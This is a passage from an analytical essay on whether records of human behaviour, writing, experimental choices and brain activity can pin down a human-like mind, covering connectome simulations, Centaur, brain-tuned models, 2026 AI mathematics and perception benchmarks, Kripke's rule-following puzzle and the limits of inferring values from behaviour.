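The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much behaviour a wiring map determines. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the female fly's connectome. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and fitted a single number, which set the strength of all synapses at once, so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the feeding organ fire at about 80% of its maximum. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 testable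 predictions agreed with experiments on living flies.

The model did remarkably well for one so crude, but its predictions mainly concerned feeding and grooming, which rely on circuits that vary little from one fly to the next. The simulated neurons were also silent until someone activated them, unlike neurons in a living brain. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning. A model that treats all neurons alike may do much worse on a human brain.

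In September 2026, researchers from the Janelia campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Google and other organisations released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body, so programmers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. Within days, people had posted videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and the shooting game Doom.

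Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was public and found that most did not form a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track, made little use of what it saw and could not play others. In other cases, programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself. Good performance after this kind of training is weak evidence that the model works as a fly does, because a different wiring diagram might have done just as well.

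More careful work joins the map to a realistic body. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a machine-learning model that links neurons in the nerve cord to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that prompting the virtual fly to walk left or right produced activity in neurons descending from the brain that resembled recordings from living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This is better evidence than a video of a moving fly because it compares neural activity in the model with neural activity in the animal and tests whether that activity causes the movement.

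Brain simulations still mostly lack the ability to learn. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration by the company Eon Systems in which a simulated fly brain made a simulated body walk and groom itself. The model has no rules for changing its connections, so it cannot form a memory, whereas a living fly can learn to avoid opponents that have beaten it. A copy of a person that also lacked such rules might answer its first question as the person would, then forget having answered it.

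### Models that predict activity in new situations

Other researchers leave out the wiring and train a network to predict recorded activity, which is closer to the learning objective that a complete recording would supply. Simeon and colleagues trained models on recordings from 284 worms, and the models predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which more data reduced the error, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from 8,400 worms. The models received no information about what the worms were sensing, so part of the error may come from missing inputs rather than a failure to learn how the neurons work.

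A test on zebrafish addresses underdetermination more directly. Immer and colleagues used a two-hour recording of one larva in nine situations, such as flashing lights or a drifting pattern. They trained a network on eight and tested it on the ninth. The network predicted the next moment of activity better than later ones, and accurate long forecasts remain difficult for all the models tried on this recording. Training first on two other fish did not help.

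The most successful model of this kind predicts neural activity in mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Eric Wang and colleagues recorded activity in the visual cortex of several mice while the mice watched natural videos, including clips from action films. Their network learned a core shared by all the mice and a smaller part specific to each one. With little further training, it could predict responses in a new mouse. It also predicted responses to noise patterns and moving dots, which look nothing like natural videos.

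The team then applied the model to a mouse from the MICrONS project, which combined recordings of activity in the visual cortex with a wiring map of the same tissue. They could predict each neuron's anatomical type, and something about which other neurons it connects to, from what the model had learned about its responses. Activity therefore carries information about wiring, although predicting connections better than chance is much easier than recovering the whole diagram. The model covers one part of the brain and one kind of input, so its success does not show how a similar model would handle decisions or memories.

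Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. A model trained on brain activity lies between the two. If the person never thought of the memory during the recording, this model has no more information about it than the one trained on the diary.

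### Choosing among the models that fit

People and machines that learn from examples face underdetermination, yet they often generalise correctly. A good inductive bias may be enough to choose the right model among those that fit. For example, many curves pass through a set of points taken from a few cycles of a wave. A standard neural network will usually predict the curve well between the points but go wrong beyond the last one. A learner biased towards repeating patterns will continue the curve correctly from the same points.

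This is a strong reply to Moore's theorem. The machine that copies the original for a thousand steps and then does something else is possible, but nobody would expect to find it in the box. Solomonoff induction also gives it less weight, because a program for that machine has to include the count and the change in behaviour. A person who has never offered the coffee drinker tea can sensibly guess whether she would accept it, based on what other coffee drinkers do. The mouse model owes much of its success to similar use of data from other animals. The zebrafish result suggests that such data does not always help, although two extra fish are a small sample.

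But an inductive bias can fill in missing details only if they follow a pattern. Writing down a ten-digit code takes about 33 bits. Ignoring the bits needed to describe the rest of the lock, Solomonoff induction therefore gives a lock with one particular patternless code about a ten-billionth of the weight of a box that never opens. There are ten billion possible codes, so all the locks together have roughly as much weight as the box. After a million failed attempts, a lock is therefore still a serious possibility under this method, but the method provides no basis for preferring one untried patternless code to another.

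People also carry arbitrary information of this kind. The coffee drinker may remember the telephone number of her childhood home but never think of it during the recording. No inductive bias could then recover the number from the recording. A detailed enough brain scan might, if her synapses store the number and researchers know how to read it. Someone who wants an exact copy of her therefore has a good reason to scan her brain as well as record its activity.

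The missing number matters much less to an engineer who wants human-like intelligence in general, because a person who had forgotten it would be just as human. The engineer needs to get right how people recognise, learn, remember and make mistakes, and much of that is common to many people and comes up many times a day. Recordings of many people would show these processes in a wide range of situations, and could let a learner acquire a suitable bias from the data.

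That leaves abilities that people share but did not use in any of the recordings, such as coping with a disaster unlike any that has happened. Like Immer and colleagues, engineers can get some idea of how well a model would do by withholding whole kinds of situation from training instead of random moments. They could also stimulate a brain in ways that never occur naturally and check whether the model responds the same way. The researcher who wrongly concluded that B drives C would have found her mistake by silencing B once.

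## What training on human text, choices and brain data has produced

Nobody has a complete recording of a person, but engineers have trained models on three kinds of partial record. Language models learn from what people have written. A model called Centaur also learned from the choices people made in psychology experiments, and several smaller models have learned from brain scans. What these models can do gives some idea of how much the missing information matters.

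### What writing leaves out

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that text preserves people's results but omits most of the thinking behind them. "The discovery process isn't trained," he wrote in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. His example was mathematics. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they found their ideas, but nearly all the others publish a tidy proof, without the false starts or the combinations of ideas they briefly considered and dropped. Benson-Tilsen thinks they could not write most of this down even if they tried, because people can't observe their own thinking in that much detail.

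He also distinguished between copying an idea and arriving at it. He argued that a child works out for herself what a chair is, even though others already have the idea, and later learns the word, while a language model picks up the concept from people. In an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he had described a language model's concepts as mostly "in the data". A model could combine them in new ways up to a point but, unlike people, could not rework them to fit an unfamiliar context.

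Training a model to predict the text of finished proofs rewards some ability to find proofs, because a model that can work out the next line will predict it better than one that can't. But it doesn't reward finding them the way mathematicians did, because their false starts are not in the text.

Demski accepted that a model trained only to imitate text could at best do what people produce plenty of examples of, but he thought later kinds of training raised this limit. For problems with checkable answers, engineers can let a model reason at length, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and train it on those. The limit then depends on what people can test, and they can test for performance far above their own.

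Suppose a model tries two approaches to a type of problem equally often, and one works in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%. About 91% of the successful attempts then use the better approach, so training on them makes the model favour it, even if no textbook recommends it. This is a good answer to the worry that mathematicians never wrote down their false starts, because the model produces its own and the checker separates them from the successes. But the model learns the approaches that work for it, which may not be the ones that work for people.

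Demski also pointed out how much one might deduce by combining what people already know. He called this the "deductive closure" of existing knowledge, and he thought a model might go further by inferring general patterns. In one experiment he cited, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had merely attached a label to something it already understood.

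At the time, Demski agreed that language models were poor at novel work. When he asked one to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, often circular reasoning. He expected models to improve, and predicted that they would eventually have to invent new abstractions as they reasoned to get better at proving theorems. Benson-Tilsen expected models to master more and more tasks without becoming much more creative.

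### AI mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers containing results by an "internal frontier model" on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems and spent an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on each result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with the company's internal Claude models. The formal version of the proof is 17 million lines long (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

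*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight to find.

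Many of the proofs combine known ideas, as Demski expected. One shows that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the primes are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve result, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

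The mathematician Roman Sauer gave a more personal example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from another field. He found the trick, along with two papers that build on it, in the model's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

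These results refute the view that a system trained largely on finished text cannot do original mathematics. Benson-Tilsen could reply that joining two existing methods is not originating an idea, but a definition of originality that excludes the 2026 proofs would probably exclude most published mathematics too. Sauer also repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the papers contained "clever new ideas", and he expected mathematicians who understood these ideas to find many more uses for them.

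Mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures should be, as Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out. The evidence is much weaker for this part of mathematics, because people had already posed the problems that OpenAI's model solved. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that the hard part of one of his own theorems was sensing that there should be a theorem of that sort and finding the concepts that made it easy to express, not stating or proving it. A computer can't easily check whether a conjecture is worth making, so Demski's kind of training is harder to apply here.

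Even checking a proof requires someone to state the problem correctly. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives an example of a faulty statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. The post shows a short piece of code that looks like this theorem but is false because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all. For example, the code for a paper that settles a conjecture from 1960 covers only one corollary.

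Lean accepts any valid proof, whether or not a person could have thought of it. So these successes are strong evidence that the model performs well but very weak evidence that it thinks as mathematicians do. The model's papers also present finished proofs, so they have the same gap that Benson-Tilsen found in human papers. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with a summary of the model's attempts. Even with full records of the model's attempts, a comparison would need similar records from mathematicians, and hardly any exist.

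### A model trained on ten million choices

Psychology experiments record something closer to human thinking, because participants' choices include their hesitations, bad guesses and changes of mind. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and learning, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and what happened next.

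Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on these transcripts and called the result Centaur. They kept the original weights fixed and added new ones equal to about 0.15% of the total. Their objective was the log loss from the coffee example, computed only on the participants' choices.

To test Centaur, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The last column below gives each average loss as a typical probability, calculated as e^(−loss).

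| Model | Average log loss per choice | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in nearly every experiment, which is impressive for a single model because each of the others had to handle only one kind of task. But it's hard to tell from the table how close Centaur is to a perfect model of the participants, because nobody knows the minimum expected loss for these experiments. For the coffee drinker's answers, that minimum is 0.61. Centaur's loss of 0.44 could be close to the minimum for these experiments or well above it.

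Predicting the choices of new participants in a familiar experiment is also an easy test of generalisation, so Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments that differed more from its training data. One replaced the spaceship story in a decision task Centaur had seen with a story about magic carpets. Another gave participants three options, where the training experiments of that type had offered two. A third tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three, and better than a specialised model in the two for which one was available. This is good evidence that it learned something more general than the habits of participants in the 160 experiments it was trained on.

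Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well but dispute what follows from that. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) gave it tasks on which people have well-known limits. People can usually repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat 256. It also gave reaction times of a millisecond, far too fast for any person.

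The digits are a clear case of underdetermination. A language model can look back at everything in its input, so it has to learn to forget as people do. The loss trains it to do so only where the transcripts show people forgetting, and evidently this training did not carry over to a simple list of digits. Adding more memory experiments to the training data would probably fix this failure, but it might not fix others that nobody has looked for.

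Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions but kept the task the same. One version removed the description of the experiment, and another told the model always to answer with the letter J. A model that understood the second version should have answered J every time and predicted the original participants' choices very badly. Yet on some tasks Centaur still predicted those choices better than the specialised models did. It did best with the true instructions, so they had some effect, but it seems to have relied heavily on patterns in the earlier choices.

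Such patterns can make a model look more human than it is. Suppose a participant is choosing between two slot machines and eventually finds the one that pays more. From then on, a model that predicts she will repeat her last choice will nearly always be right, although it has learned nothing about slot machines. If the same model plays by itself, it will stay with whichever machine it tried first.

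Binz and colleagues therefore let Centaur play some of the experiments alone, and reported that its scores and strategies resembled people's. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) agreed that Centaur was good at predicting a person's next choice, but found that the behaviour it produced by itself differed systematically from people's. The two results come from different experiments, so they don't strictly conflict. Together they suggest that Centaur can stand in for participants in some tasks but not others, and that its prediction score is a poor guide to which tasks those are.

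Although Centaur has been criticised for having no theory, Binz and colleagues had already described a way to use it to find one. In a study of how people choose between products, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple rule did not, and used these to improve the rule. The revised rule predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur and was short enough to read. This is a reasonable defence of Centaur as a scientific instrument, but the claim that Centaur itself works like a mind would need evidence about what happens inside it.

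Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did, although Centaur had trained only on choices. This limited evidence suggests that learning to match people's choices may have made Centaur's internal workings slightly more like theirs.

### Models trained on brain recordings

Other researchers have included brain data in the training objective. Most of them use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. It gives a reading every second or two, and each point in the image typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The recordings are therefore far from complete, and these studies test whether a model can learn from even such a coarse record of brain activity.

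In *Improving semantic understanding in speech language models via brain-tuning* (2025), Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva further trained pretrained speech models to predict the fMRI scans of people listening to stories. Speech models tend to rely on the sound of words more than their meaning. After the extra training, the models relied less on sound, predicted activity in the brain's language areas better, and improved on tests that require some grasp of meaning.

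To check whether any further training would have helped as much, Moussa and colleagues trained other models on scrambled brain scans, or on the same stories without scans. These models improved less, which suggests that the scans themselves helped.

In a second study, *Brain-tuning improves generalizability and efficiency of brain alignment in speech models* (2025), Moussa and Toneva trained each model on several people's scans at once. The models then needed only about a fifth as much data to predict a new person's scans, and their predictions of brain activity improved by up to 50%. Predictions of fMRI are usually weak, so a large relative gain can be a small absolute one. If the correlation between predicted and actual activity rises from 0.10 to 0.15, that is a gain of 50%, but the share of variation explained rises only from 1% to about 2%. The reduced need for data is arguably more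 important, because it suggests that the model learned something common to many brains, as Gwern had hoped when proposing to switch from one person's recordings to another's.

Maëlle Freteault and colleagues (2025) used far more data per person in *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data*. Six people watched 36 hours of the television series *Friends* in a scanner. The researchers trained a small sound-recognition network on three seasons and tested it on the fourth. The network became substantially better at predicting each person's brain activity, including in areas outside those that handle sight and hearing. It also improved on unrelated listening tasks, mainly those with few training examples. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Anuja Negi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of written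 language using brain scans of bilingual people reading in English and Chinese. The models improved on most tests, including some in languages the participants did not know well.

The study closest to Marblestone's combined loss is a slightly older one on vision. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Joel Dapello and colleagues trained a network to label photographs and to match neural recordings from monkeys that had seen the same kinds of image. The network was harder to fool with adversarial examples than networks that learned only the labels, and its pattern of mistakes was closer to people's. Marblestone had hoped for the improved robustness, but the closer match to human mistakes is more relevant to human-like intelligence, because a network could easily have satisfied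 both parts of the loss without it.

Training on brain data can make a model somewhat more human-like in ways that the loss doesn't directly require. The gains so far are modest, and the models are small by current standards. The speech and language studies also mostly measured performance and how well models predicted brain activity, and both can improve in a model that still misunderstands a story in ways no human listener would.

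### The same picture from two different networks

A model's outputs can match another system's perfectly while its internal workings differ. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) give an unusually clear example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's position as input and outputs that point's colour, so running it on every point produces the picture.

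Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose a picture she liked, the site made variations on it, and she or someone else chose again. After many generations this produced a picture of a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues then used standard training to make a network with the same architecture reproduce that picture, and the two skulls looked almost identical.

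The researchers changed one weight at a time in each network to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made an eye wink, and the face stayed recognisable. In the trained network, most changes distorted the picture in ways that had nothing to do with faces. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation", because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the two sides, in several unconnected pieces (fractured), and a single weight affects several unrelated features (entangled).

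In most of the earlier examples of underdetermination, the data left out some situations, such as offering the coffee drinker tea. Here the training data covered every point in the picture, but the two networks still work differently inside. Adjusting one weight in the bred network can make the skull laugh, while the trained network would have to relearn much of the face. Two systems that behave alike may therefore later learn in very different ways, and learning is a large part of human-like intelligence.

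Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same defect. This is plausible, but a network that only has to draw one skull gains little from representing faces efficiently. A large model has to handle millions of faces, sentences and sums with the same weights, which may force it to reuse what it learns. The experiment is better evidence for a different claim, that how a network learned can matter as much as its score. This supports the view that engineers should specify how a system learns as well as what it should do.

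### Testing the workings directly

If matching behaviour is not enough, a test of human-likeness must also measure a model's internal activity. Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Aran Nayebi (2025) propose such a test in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. A model passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of people or animals and its internal activity resembles a brain's as closely as one brain's resembles another's.

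The second condition sets a sensible target, because no two brains are exactly alike. If researchers can predict one person's brain activity from another's with a correlation of 0.6, a model would need to reach 0.6 to pass. A model that reached 0.4 would fail, even if that were the best score so far. Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list, would immediately fail this test, even though it would pass an hour-long conversation test.

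The result depends on how researchers measure a model's similarity to the brain. If they allow any mathematical transformation of the model's activity before the comparison, almost any large network will look similar. If they require each artificial neuron to match a real one, even two brains may look different. Poor recordings can also make the test too easy, because noise lowers the agreement between two brains and therefore the score a model has to reach. A model could pass with blurred scans and fail with better ones. The test covers only the situations in which researchers recorded brain activity.

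Behavioural tests can get stricter too. Ying and colleagues found that people often disagree with the official answers on AI benchmarks, so they recommend scoring models against the full spread of people's answers. Centaur's training already does something like this for choices in experiments. Few tests do it for ordinary tasks, where a model's mistakes may reveal more than its successes.

### Mistakes that people would not make

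*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, a model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. For another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly.

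The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They solved every group when they needed to succeed only once in several tries, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. They usually had the ability a question required, but sometimes failed to use it. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

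Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly for this effect. They developed each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and reviewers had to agree that failing it would look absurd. The exam is therefore strong evidence that leading models still make mistakes that people find bizarre, but it can't measure how common these mistakes are in everyday use. People also make mistakes when they answer many easy questions, though probably on different ones.

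Other tests find larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual problems that require looking over a picture several times, such as counting its separate regions or tracing a path. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models in July 2026, got 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of problem. Claude Fable 5, which did very well on tests of reasoning and programming, got 3.5%. Newer models may do better, but in these models at least, skill at reasoning did not bring the ability to look around a picture as people do. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

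Models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of law journals on a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would, because the shelf has gaps for them. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered that there was too little space, on all three attempts. Elorian chose its examples to be striking, but random errors would probably have led to at least occasional disagreement between models or between one model's attempts.

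One likely cause is that text leaves out the obvious as well as the false starts. People rarely write down that there is room on a shelf, because anyone looking can see it. A model that learned mostly from captions and descriptions will therefore have few examples of the things people notice without mentioning. Brain recordings or eye movements might supply some of them, and Dapello and colleagues' network is weak evidence that they can.

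Engineers could also add the failed questions to the training data. During the debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, an audience member compared this to whack-a-mole, because each time engineers fix one shortcoming, another appears that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers can keep going for as long as they like, because a failed attempt to make AI more capable usually does them little harm. This is a good reply about performance, since every fix makes a model more useful, but it is less convincing about human-likeness. A person who has never seen a question about steaming mugs gets it right the first time, and a model that needed the question in its training data gives the same answer without having the ability she used to reach it.

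## Can standards of correctness and human values be read off a complete record?

When a model miscounts the mugs without steam, nearly everyone agrees it has made a mistake. People make mistakes too, but a record of what they did does not mark which of their answers were wrong or which of their choices they regretted.

Suppose a model trained on a complete recording of a person predicts her perfectly in every situation, including ones that never arose. An engineer who wants a machine to add correctly would still have to know which of the person's sums are right. Alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, also requires knowing what the person values, and people don't always choose what they value.

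### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published a puzzle about correctness that he had found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out as follows. A woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

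*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he asks what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". Kripke thought the sceptic's suggestion was wild and no doubt false, but he argued that if it is false, some fact about her must refute it.

The sceptic assumes that she knows everything about her past behaviour and her mind, and lets her cite any of it. This gives her at least as much information as a complete recording would give an engineer. She might say that she learned a method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. The sceptic can make the same reply to any further instruction, much as each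 of Minsky's frames needed another frame to select it.

A more natural answer is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Philosophers call such facts her dispositions. They rule out quus, but Kripke argued that they do not single out addition, because they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.

Her dispositions are finite because some numbers are too long for anyone to add. At two digits a second, a number with ten billion digits would take about 158 years to read aloud. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that agrees with addition for every number she could handle and gives 5 for all others.

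The problem of mistakes doesn't need enormous numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who always forgets to carry:

| Question | Her answer | Addition | Addition without carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 34 + 52 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 19 + 19 | 28 | 38 | 28 |
| 25 + 38 | 53 | 63 | 53 |

Most people would say she is trying to add and doing it badly. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means the function in the last column and has never made a mistake.

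### Competence and performance

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of the language, from her performance, which is what she says, including slips and sentences she loses track of. The same distinction applies to arithmetic. Someone who can add has a competence that covers all numbers, but she makes mistakes when she is tired and can't finish a sum when the numbers are too long.

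A recording contains only performance. To infer competence from it, a researcher has to discard the person's mistakes and extend what remains to cases beyond the person's limits. Kripke's argument makes this look circular, because the researcher can't recognise a mistake without already knowing which function the person is trying to compute. For example, one researcher might say that the woman in the table is trying to add but fails to carry, while another might say that she is flawlessly computing a different function, addition without carrying, and both would predict exactly the same answers.

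A loss function that scores predictions cannot settle their disagreement. A model of this woman gets the lowest log loss on 19 + 19 by answering 28, as she does, although the correct sum is 38.

### Looking for a standard

One way to separate competence from performance is to ask what a person would say under ideal conditions. Simon Blackburn compared her to a glass that is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. She might similarly be disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but she might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, which hardly shows that she has the potential to be world champion. Kripke added that nobody knows how a person with so much extra brain would behave, and that she might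 go insane. If we instead define ideal conditions as those in which she can carry out her intention to add, we assume what the sceptic questions.

Jared Warren has proposed more modest conditions, in which the woman in the table is sober, rested and clear-headed. These conditions would exclude answers she gave while drunk, but she forgets to carry even when wide awake.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus. David Lewis argued in 1983 that someone who adds large numbers goes on as she did before, whereas someone who "quadds" them starts doing something different. Solomonoff induction also favours addition, because a program for quus needs an extra condition. Some philosophers object that people know what they mean without inferring it from the simplest account of their past. They may be right, but an engineer studying someone else has to infer what that person means from evidence.

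The woman who never carries is a worse problem for this reply. The simplest account of her answers is that she means a function without carrying and computes it perfectly. An account in which she means addition is more complex, because it has to generate the same answers and also class many of them as wrong. Choosing the simplest account therefore rules out quus, but it also means counting her mistakes as correct answers.

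In his own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual. People can say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. On this view, 28 is a mistake because her teacher and her grocer both say 38. An engineer can use this standard because a recording of a whole community would include people correcting one another.

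But communities are finite too, and a whole community can share a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper difficulty. People who credit someone with meaning addition only when her answers agree with theirs are themselves following a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes it true that they follow that rule and not another.

In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* (2024), Henry Jackman looks for the standard in the rest of the person's behaviour. Someone who calls a distant raccoon a cat in poor light is mistaken because this conflicts with her firmer disposition to call the same animal a raccoon up close, and with her belief that cats don't turn into raccoons. The woman who never carries has similar conflicts. She says 20 + 18 is 38, and would presumably agree that moving one marble from one heap to the other doesn't change the total, so by her own standards 19 + 19 can't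 be 28.

This is the best reply to the problem of mistakes, and it suits a complete recording, which would contain many such conflicts. But it requires a way to decide which dispositions should give way. Jackman mentions several, such as making as many of her beliefs true as possible or making them as coherent as possible. These can give different results, and the recording doesn't determine which to use.

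An engineer could still copy the woman. If no fact about her makes it true that she means addition, a perfect copy lacks nothing that she has. If the fact lies in her brain or her dispositions, the copy should have it too. (Boghossian has argued that facts about meaning, if they are determinate, do not depend on any more basic facts. If he is right, a copy could match her in every recorded respect and still not mean what she means.) The argument is a bigger problem for an engineer who wants to grade a machine's answers, or to build a machine that does what the woman was trying to do, because both tasks require a standard of correctness as well as a recording.

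### One set of choices, many possible values

The same problem arises with values, where a wrong answer could do more harm. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward from her behaviour, instead of training a system on a known reward. A system given this inferred reward could then pursue it better than she does, or in situations she has never faced. Most methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from random errors. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and these methods are likely to treat a habitual mistake as a preference.

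Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all her rationality and all her biases. Her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation, is then

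π = *p*(*R*).

The observer knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so more data cannot help, unlike in the case of the coffee drinker who was never offered tea. The observer must split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Suppose that the coffee drinker always has tea at lunch. Late at night she always has coffee, and then she lies awake. At least four accounts fit these choices:

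| Account of her | Reward at lunch | Reward at night | How she chooses | What a helpful machine would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Takes the higher reward | Tea at lunch, coffee at night |
| Anti-rational | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee −1 | Takes the lower reward | Coffee at lunch, tea at night |
| No preferences | Both 0 | Both 0 | Has tea at lunch and coffee at night, whatever the rewards | Anything |
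| Tempted | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes the higher reward at lunch but gives in to a craving at night | Tea both times |

Most people would choose the last account, at least if she complained about her sleep. But all four predict her choices perfectly, and a machine trying to help her would act differently under each.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy, as in the third row. They also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no cautious strategy avoids the problem. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward that fits the person's behaviour would be at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

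### Why simplicity does not help

Arguments of this kind usually fail once a learner prefers simple explanations, as Solomonoff induction does. The surprising part of the paper is that this preference doesn't help here. The argument has three steps:

1. Any account of the person can generate her policy, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
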